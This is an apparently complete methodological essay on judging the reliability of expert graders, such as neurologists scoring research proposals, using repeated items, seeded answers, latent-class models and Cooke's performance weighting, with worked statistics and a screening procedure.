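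The foundation would want to respond differently in each case. It could average the noisy pair's scores, drop the poor grader from the second pair, and ask the third pair what they think a good proposal is. It can't tell which case it faces from the agreement between the two neurologists, but it can from repeated items. The table assumes that a grader's errors don't carry over from one reading to the next.

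| Pair | Kappa between graders | Kappa between each grader's own readings | CWS index of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally noisy | 0.48 | 0.48 and 0.48 | 1.9 and 1.9 |
| One excellent, one poor | 0.48 | 0.92 and 0.25 | 12.8 and 1.3 |
| Consistent, with different standards | 0.48 | 0.96 and 0.96 | 25 and 25 |

An old formula from psychology, the correction for attenuation, combines the two kinds of agreement:

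Match between standards = κ between graders / √(κ of first grader's readings × κ of second grader's readings)

The result is 1 for the first two pairs, who disagree only because of noise, and 0.5 for the third. It can't distinguish a different standard from a stable misconception.

Without repeats, researchers have had to look for other evidence of why graders disagree. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions between their researchers and had an AI model classify the reasons for disagreement. In 32% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing or didn't know about earlier work. In 44%, the two researchers had different expectations about what would work, or gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. The panel's disagreements therefore seem to reflect a good deal of both noise and differing standards. Only the misunderstandings and gaps in knowledge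 are clearly mistakes, and a careful second reading might correct some of them.

The HealthBench dataset is larger but harder to interpret. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. This figure reflects differences in leniency, so a physician who approved 77% of replies at random would look average.

The criterion accounted for another 15.8%, and 81.8% was left over. This remainder combines lasting differences in how physicians judge particular replies with noise that changes from day to day. The two can't be separated because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that noise could make up 20% to 40% of the remainder. They cite an earlier study in which pathologists saw the same biopsy of an abnormal but noncancerous breast lesion twice and repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the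 time.

One cause of disagreement that a test designer could address was unclear or incomplete questions. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the patient's question was ambiguous or left out relevant information, compared with 13.2% when there was no such uncertainty. Where medicine had no settled answer, they split on 13.4%. If the same is true of research proposals, the foundation might reduce disagreement by requiring each proposal to state its sample size and budget, even though nobody knows whether the amyloid hypothesis is right.

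Borgohain and Mariathas did not use a latent-class model to estimate individual physicians' error rates. The data look suitable for one, since each physician gave about 330 verdicts on average, but the model would have to allow for some criteria being much easier than others.

### Graders who saw the same answers again

Two small medical studies asked graders to repeat their work. In one of them, *Evaluating DeepResearch and DeepThink in anterior cruciate ligament surgery patient education* (Gültekin, Inoue and colleagues, 2025), two orthopedic surgeons scored 20 chatbot answers about knee surgery on four scales from 1 to 4. A week later they scored the answers again without access to their earlier scores. The intraclass correlation between the two rounds was 0.62 for one surgeon and 0.67 for the other. Between the two surgeons it was 0.80.

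Oddly, the two surgeons agreed with each other (0.80) more than with themselves (0.62 and 0.67). The formula above gives a match between their standards of 0.80 / √(0.62 × 0.67), or 1.24, but a perfect match is 1. One possible explanation is that 0.80 describes the average of the two surgeons' scores, since Gültekin and colleagues don't specify which version they calculated. The figure for a single surgeon would then be 0.67 and the match 1.03, which is what we would expect from two people who share a standard and apply it somewhat noisily.

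Going by the reported averages, both surgeons gave every answer the full 4 points on the scale for consistency with medical guidelines. The intraclass correlation for that scale should therefore be undefined, but the study reports 0.85. This casts doubt on its other reliability figures too.

In *Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions* (Smyth and Tsichlaki, 2026), a consultant orthodontist scored 60 chatbot answers about jaw surgery, then rescored 20 of them four weeks later in a new random order. A second researcher also scored all 60.

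| Scale | Kappa between the orthodontist's two readings | Kappa between the two graders |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Trustworthiness of the information | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Overall quality | 0.75 | 0.73 |

With only 20 repeated answers, each figure in the middle column could easily be off by 0.2 or more, so the differences between the columns mean little. The figures suggest that the orthodontist disagreed with the colleague about as much as with their own earlier readings, which again suggests that the two shared a standard but applied it with some noise. Both columns may somewhat overstate agreement, because one chatbot refused to answer three of the questions and the scoring rules gave a refusal the lowest mark for accuracy and quality, which left nothing to disagree about on those answers.

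Neither study calculated a CWS index, but one can be calculated from the published figures. The orthodontist's index is between 3.2 and 4.9, depending on the scale, and the surgeons' are 4.3 and 5.1. These values are similar to the 3.2 for the annotators in the drug-discovery study described earlier. They are well above 1, the value expected from noise, but any single score could still contain considerable error. Neither study checked whether the more consistent grader was also more accurate.

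### What a rubric can and can't do

A rubric, or set of written scoring rules, can raise agreement a great deal. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a mock Thai bar exam that 42 law students and eight AI models took. Three trained examiners graded the same 15 essay answers from 0 to 10. Their agreement over all 15 answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.36. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

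Nearly all the disagreement came from one question. Alpha was 0.75 on the ten answers to the other two questions and −0.34 on the five answers to this one, because the official rules had no instructions for grading an answer that reaches the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Three answers did this. One examiner gave them 1 or 2 points, and the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8.

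The strict examiner agreed well with the others where the rules were clear and judged the same way each time the rules were unclear, so was probably not careless. This looks like the third pair of neurologists, who were each consistent but had different standards. A new rule about missing citations, whether strict or lenient, would make the examiners agree more, even if it was a bad rule.

Choosing AI judges by their agreement with such a panel would also favor the majority's reading. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 AI models grade the same answers. On the disputed answers, 22 models gave scores at or near the majority's, and none of the 26 consistently matched the strict examiner.

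Rubrics also raise agreement by directing graders to things that are easy to count. Kumar and colleagues found high agreement on whether a reply gave practical advice (a median weighted kappa of 0.77) or explored the other person's experiences (0.76). Agreement was only 0.29 on whether the reply communicated an understanding of those experiences. A developer could report a higher kappa by dropping that last question, though it may matter most to someone in distress.

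Training also raises agreement among graders. *The use of different artificial intelligence-powered chatbots to answer questions* reports that two dental specialists reached kappas between 0.74 and 0.85 on chatbot answers after practicing on 40 other answers and settling their differences. In *Play Favorites* (2025), trained annotators matched the labels of a more experienced team 91% of the time on average. That is good evidence that they had learned the guidelines, but little evidence of whether the guidelines were right. James adds that tight deadlines can push graders toward superficial judgments, which may raise agreement for the wrong reason.

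More detailed rubrics may not always help, even in getting graders to agree. In HealthBench, the choice of criterion explained at most 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Most of the disagreement came from how a particular reply related to a particular criterion, which is hard to anticipate when writing a rubric.

### Long answers and polished ones

Repeating items takes a long time when the outputs are long. A single comparison in GDPval took more than an hour on average, so ten repeats would take an expert more than a day's work. Graders may also seem more consistent than they are because they remember their earlier answers, as may have happened in the study of pilots. Neither of the two medical studies tested for this.

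A longer interval may help. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, then did it again months later. The expert drew the boundaries in much the same places but changed many of the labels in all three myths, so evidently the expert wasn't just repeating remembered labels. But a result from one reader of ancient literature is weak evidence about neurologists, and the foundation has to choose this month.

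Polished writing is a different kind of problem because it can mislead a grader in the same way on both readings. There is some evidence that AI systems write more convincingly than they plan. In a blinded expert review for *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI-written research proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The reviewers evidently didn't judge expected success by presentation alone, or the two ratings would have been closer together. But they may still have overrated the weaker ideas, and their ratings of expected success were only predictions.

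Professionals take appearance into account when they grade AI outputs. The model that did best in GDPval stood out for formatting and layout, while another was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Rewarding layout isn't necessarily a mistake when grading a slide deck, because layout is part of the job. Layout matters much less in a research proposal, and a neurologist grading one may not notice how much it affects the score.

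We can't tell from agreement figures how often this happens. In HealthBench, physicians were not significantly more likely to disagree about long replies than about short ones. Length may not have affected them, or it may have affected them all in the same way.

### Graders who ask a chatbot

A grader can also hand part of the work to an AI system. How often this happens is unknown, and what follows about its effects is conjecture. Graders certainly have the opportunity. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a survey of more than 1,000 physicians that didn't cover grading but found that 45% used OpenEvidence, an AI tool for medical questions, and 15.6% used ChatGPT for clinical queries.

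Suppose two neurologists are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, so they agree on 68% of the proposals. Now suppose both copy the same chatbot's verdicts on the same half of the proposals, and the chatbot is also right 80% of the time. Their accuracy stays at 80%, but their agreement rises to 84%. An analyst who assumed independent errors would conclude that each is right 91% of the time. If the chatbot gives the same verdicts a month later, each neurologist's agreement with their own first reading also rises from 68% to 84%. Copying would therefore raise their scores on both families of tests.

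Comparing graders with each other would probably not expose one who secretly submitted an AI's verdicts. In Dorm and Vesterbacka's study, the main AI judge had an average kappa of 0.59 with the individual experts, compared with 0.48 among the experts themselves. An expert who had submitted the AI judge's verdicts would have looked like the most reliable member of the panel. In GDPval, an automated grader agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, not far below their 70.8% agreement with each other.

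How much consistency a grader would gain by copying a chatbot depends on the chatbot. The AI evaluators' repeated scores in the counseling study had intraclass correlations of 0.85 to 0.94, whereas the most reliable judge in one test in *Rating Roulette* (2025) gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Copying might also reduce discrimination. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), an AI annotator used three of the five available labels over fifty judgments, while one person used four and another used all five.

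Shvets suggests looking for copying in the pattern of repeated labels. The human expert's second set of labels followed much the same sequence as the first but started one step earlier or later, while the AI models' labels changed at the same places each time. Labels that are too stable would then be a warning sign. The idea is worth testing on more than one person, but it is hard to reconcile with the CWS index, which is highest for that kind of stability.

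## How should graders be screened when few answers can be checked?

No single test detects every kind of bad grader, so the foundation should use several and hide them among the ordinary proposals. A sensible procedure has six steps.

1. Choose test proposals that cover the range of quality the neurologists will actually meet, since a wider or narrower range distorts the CWS index, and give everyone the same ones. Drafts from stronger and weaker AI systems would supply some range.

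2. Put about ten proposals back into the pile as hidden repeats, as far from the first copies as the schedule allows. This catches neurologists whose scores are mostly noise. Research proposals are easy to recognize, so the second copy should have a new title, reordered sections and reworded sentences. A neurologist who then gives a very different score is either inconsistent or swayed by wording, and both are faults.

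3. Calculate discrimination and inconsistency separately, then their ratio. The separate figures distinguish a neurologist who barely uses the scale from one whose scores jump around. Ten repeats give a rough ratio, so only a very low one should count against anyone.

4. Add edited pairs in which one version is clearly better, like those that Chen and colleagues gave to AI judges. The foundation could delete a control group, or cut a trial from 400 patients to 40, and see whether the score falls. This catches graders who have the scale backwards or who reward length, whom repeats cannot catch. If neurologists would recognize the second version, each can read only one version of every proposal, and the foundation can compare the average scores of intact and damaged proposals. That takes more proposals, because their other differences add noise.

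5. Add seeded items, which are items with known answers placed unannounced among the rest. Old proposals whose studies have since finished would do, with names and dates removed. Edited pairs test only for flaws that somebody thought of, whereas seeded items can expose a misconception shared by the whole panel and the person who wrote the edits.

6. Only then fit a latent-class model, once assuming that the neurologists' errors are independent and once allowing for shared errors. The model catches leniency and severity, and comparing the two versions shows whether anyone's rank depends on the assumption of independence. By this stage the foundation has already removed the random graders, and it has some known answers to hold the estimates in place.

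With only three neurologists, the version that allows for shared errors has more unknowns than the votes can determine. A few known answers can supply the missing information.

### A partial answer key

In the amyloid bias example, two explanations fit the votes equally well: either X is the best of the three neurologists, or Y is nearly perfect. When Y and Z outvote X, they are right 32.5% of the time under the first explanation and 98% under the second. If the foundation checks one such proposal and finds that X was right, that result is 34 times as probable under the first explanation as under the second (67.5% against 2%). Checking a proposal on which all three agree would do almost nothing to distinguish the explanations, because the three are about equally likely to be right under either one.

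Albert and Dodd (2008), in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters*, turned this idea into a general method. Researchers establish the true condition of some patients, then fit the model to all patients, verified or not. Albert and Dodd had earlier warned that it is hard to choose between models of shared errors, and they found the choice easier with partial verification. They applied the method to digital X-rays for stomach cancer. According to a National Institutes of Health summary, *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, when even a small percentage of cases were verified, the kind of dependence the analyst assumed had little effect on the estimated error rates.

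Later simulations suggest that a small percentage of known answers isn't always enough. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, simulated five imperfect tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic infection, with true infection status known for none, 20% or 50% of the people. In the hardest setting, 8% of 250 people were infected, and a hidden property of each person affected all five tests. With no known answers, the average error in a test's estimated sensitivity ranged from about 40 percentage points too low to 20 too high. With 20% known, the largest average error was about 10 points. Fitting the wrong model did little harm compared with having no known answers.

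Koukounari and colleagues also found that different models could give similar results that were badly wrong, so getting the same rank for a neurologist in both versions of step 6 is only mildly reassuring. When a condition is rare and the models fit poorly, the researchers recommend collecting some known answers, and say that having them for even 20% of cases can drastically improve the estimates. In their smaller samples, 20% meant 50 people. For the foundation's forty proposals it would be only eight, though each known answer would still help.

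To save money, the foundation might check only the proposals on which the neurologists disagree. Simply counting correct verdicts would then understate their accuracy. In the example, the neurologists disagree on 40% of the proposals, and on those X is right 79% of the time, Y 54% and Z 29%. Z would look worse than a coin toss, although Z is right 70% of the time overall. The foundation can correct for this by checking, for example, a random half of the disputed proposals and a random tenth of the unanimous ones, then counting each checked disputed proposal twice and each checked unanimous one ten times. Albert and Dodd's analysis covers both random checking and checking that depends on the verdicts.

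All of this requires several people to judge the same items, but many experts never do. Doctors, for example, each see different patients. Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva (2025) developed a method for this situation in *A Machine Learning Framework for Assessing Experts’ Decision Quality*. It combines an expert's many past decisions with a few checked ones.

Their tests included sales-tax audits and judgments of whether film reviews were positive. *Picking the Right Doctor?*, an article from Saar-Tsechansky's business school, Texas McCombs, says the method matched or beat every alternative and estimated doctors' misdiagnosis rates 41% more accurately than another algorithm. Saar-Tsechansky cautions that its accuracy may vary between contexts. The method would suit a foundation better if it had thousands of old scores from each neurologist than if it had forty from each.

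### Cooke's performance scoring

Roger Cooke's method uses seeded questions to decide how much weight each expert should get. For each question, an expert gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. For example, the foundation might ask what percentage of patients dropped out of a trial whose results are about to appear.

The three numbers create four ranges, and the truth should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. de Nooy (2025), in *Cooke’s Classical Model*, sets out the calculation. For M questions,

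Mismatch = 2M × (sum over the four ranges of s × ln(s / p))

where s is the share of true values that landed in a range and p is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst multiplies it by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, because ranges too wide to be useful can still earn a good calibration score. Experts below a cutoff get no weight in the panel's combined forecast, and the others get weight in proportion to their scores.

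In de Nooy's example, two experts gave almost identical answers to ten questions but had calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.39. The true values fell in the first expert's four ranges 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. The second expert's middle estimates were exactly right four times, and exact hits count as falling in the range below the middle estimate, so that expert's counts were 1, 6, 2 and 1. De Nooy therefore advises against reading much into such differences, and treats one expert as better calibrated only if their score is above 0.05 and the other's is below it.

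Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected 49 studies with 516 experts. Only 133, about a quarter, scored above 0.05, but most panels had at least one who did. To test whether weighting experts by performance improved forecasts, they calculated the weights from about 80% of each study's seeded questions and scored the panel's forecasts on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower forecasts, since calibration was slightly worse, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

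They also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck, by shuffling each panel's answers among its members a thousand times. The real panel's average calibration exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones in 20 studies, whereas two or three would be expected by luck alone.

Some experts are better calibrated than others, but it is often impossible to tell which from a handful of questions. One panel of 20 experts on melting ice sheets answered 16 seeded questions. Cooke and colleagues set the experts' weights using different sets of 13 of these questions. Eight experts received some weight with at least one set, and seven of those eight received no weight with some sets and all of it with others.

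Robert Clemen's 2008 result was less favorable to performance weights. He left out one seeded question at a time and predicted it from the others, and performance weights won in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, replies that this procedure is biased and illustrates this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. But if the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert looks better and gets four fifths of the weight, so the combined forecast gives heads 68%. The analyst then tests this forecast on the omitted tail. Leaving out a head has the reverse effect, so the weights always favor the expert who was wrong about the omitted result. Cooke has an obvious stake in the dispute, but his arithmetic is right.

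### Does skill on checkable questions carry over?

Clemen and Cooke tested experts on questions with known answers, but the foundation cares about proposals whose merit nobody will know for years. A neurologist who is good at guessing dropout rates may be poor at recognizing a promising idea. Cooke says that in most studies nobody can observe the quantities of interest in time for the decision, so direct tests of this objection are rare.

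In *Knowing Your Annotator*, Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues (2023) first tested 20 people on two tasks with exact answers. The participants turned a mouse wheel to track the brightness of a green screen for a minute, then the pitch of a tone for another minute. They then watched 30 one-minute videos of shooting games and continuously rated how engaged the player was, which has no correct answer. Performance on the first two tasks predicted who would be reliable on the third with up to 80% accuracy.

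Barthet and colleagues measured reliability on the videos by agreement with the median rating of the person's own group, so anyone who shared a misconception common to the group would have counted as reliable. Half of the participants were trained researchers in a supervised room and half were online workers using their own equipment, and this difference could explain much of the link. The result suggests that attentive people are attentive on both kinds of task, but it doesn't show that good judgment carries over.

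Even a perfect test of skill on checkable proposals would be a limited guide to skill on uncheckable ones. If the two skills had a correlation of 0.5, the better of two neurologists on checkable proposals would also be the better one on uncheckable proposals only two times in three. Failing an easy seeded item is more informative than passing it, because carelessness and ignorance of basic trial design will harm a neurologist's judgment of almost any proposal.

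Old proposals resemble new ones more closely than trivia questions do, but their outcomes are imperfect answers because a study can fail even when its proposal was excellent. Test sets of mammograms for radiologists have a similar problem. *Establishing a gold standard for test sets* (2013) explains that knowing which women had cancer isn't enough to determine which ones a radiologist should have called back, since some cancers are invisible on the image and some harmless findings need another look. Test designers therefore ask experts for the right answer, which assumes that the experts agree.

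### How many seeded items?

If a grader gets a share p of n seeded items right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 50 items and an accuracy of 80%, the margin is 11 percentage points either way, so the grader's true accuracy could be anywhere from 69% to 91%. To tell a grader with accuracy p from one with accuracy q, the foundation needs about

Items per grader = 7.85 × (p × (1 − p) + q × (1 − q)) / (p − q)²

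The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Telling 80% from 70% takes about 290 items per grader. If each proposal takes an hour to read, the neurologist would need more than seven weeks of full-time work before scoring any proposal the foundation is considering.

The figure of 290 items assumes that the graders' errors are unrelated and that the answer key is correct. If both graders read the same items and are both wrong on 12% of them, twice the share expected if their errors were unrelated, about 200 items are enough, because the hard items affect both graders alike. But if the answer key is wrong at random 10% of the time, the graders will appear to be 74% and 66% accurate, and about 510 items are needed.

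Excluding people who do no better than guessing takes far fewer checked answers. The table gives the chance of passing a test of 20 yes-or-no items, half of them truly good, at two pass marks.

| True accuracy | Passes with 13 or more right | Passes with 15 or more right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 2% |
| 60% | 42% | 13% |
| 70% | 77% | 42% |
| 80% | 97% | 80% |
| 90% | Over 99% | 99% |

A pass mark of 13 out of 20 removes most guessers and keeps nearly everyone who is right 80% of the time. A pass mark of 15 would turn away one in five of those good graders. Neither mark does much to separate graders who are right 70% of the time from those who are right 80% of the time. If the foundation ranked one grader of each kind by their results on the 20 items, it would put them in the wrong order about 23% of the time. With 50 items, it would do so about 12% of the time.

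Cooke obtained similar figures for calibration. An overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, outscores a perfectly calibrated one 24% of the time on five questions and 14% on ten.

The foundation should therefore use the screen to exclude its worst graders, but it has little basis for naming a best neurologist. It should then average the remaining graders' scores, with equal weights unless the differences between graders are very large.

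Using several tests also increases the chance of excluding someone unfairly. If a competent neurologist has a 5% chance of failing each of five unrelated tests, the chance of failing at least one is 23%. The chance of failing two or more is only 2%, so it's safer to exclude people only after two failures, or to have them repeat the test they failed.

### Graders who know how the test works

A neurologist who learns that consistency counts could raise their CWS index without improving their scores. They could keep a list of their old scores and look them up, or adopt a crude rule, such as 40 points for a control group and 30 for more than 200 patients.

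Changing the titles of repeated proposals makes it harder for graders to find their earlier scores in their notes. Someone who gives all ten repeats exactly the same score as before, on a scale from 0 to 100, has probably looked up the earlier scores, unless they only use round numbers. Crude rules are harder to detect, because repeats never expose them. The best defense is to make a proposal worse in a way the rule ignores, for instance by keeping its control group but changing the measured outcome to one that is irrelevant to patients. Graders talk to one another, so the foundation should write new edits for each round.

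Accuracy on known answers is a safer basis for the foundation's bonuses than consistency or agreement. A bonus for consistency penalizes neurologists who change a score because they have learned something since the first reading, and a bonus for agreement encourages people to guess what their colleagues will say. Cooke designed his scoring so that, over many questions, experts can expect to do best by stating what they believe. The foundation can tell its neurologists that some answers are known, as long as it doesn't say which. It should use the repeats only for its own diagnosis of the grading.

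### The competent dissenter

Tests based on agreement are the most likely to exclude a valuable grader. X is the best of the three neurologists, but a foundation that trusted the model that assumes no shared errors would rank X last and might drop X from the panel.

Having an outsider reread the disputed proposals makes this mistake less likely. Y and Z outvote X on about eight of the forty proposals. Suppose an outside neurologist, who is right 80% of the time and doesn't share the bias about amyloid, reads those eight without knowing how anyone voted. The outsider will side with X on about five of them if X is the better judge, but on only about two if Y and Z are as good as the model estimates. With only eight proposals, the result could still be due to chance, but the check takes eight hours instead of 290.

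The second reader must come from outside the group that outvoted X, since someone trained at the same hospital would probably repeat the group's mistakes. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026), a study of AI diagnoses in emergency intensive care, set its answer key in a similar way. Three senior specialists diagnosed each case independently. When they disagreed, the case went to a panel that also included emergency physicians and specialists in other relevant fields.

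The foundation should also ask X for written reasons before any discussion, so that the majority can't persuade X to change the scores first. The reasons may show that X misread a proposal, noticed a flaw that the others missed, or cares more than they do about whether patients would feel a benefit. In the last case the foundation has to decide which standard it wants, because testing X's accuracy can't settle that.

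In the intensive-care study, the panel never saw cases on which the three specialists agreed. A foundation that sent its outside reader only disputed proposals would never discover a mistake that all its graders shared, so the reader should also get a few proposals on which the graders agreed, mixed in with the disputed ones.
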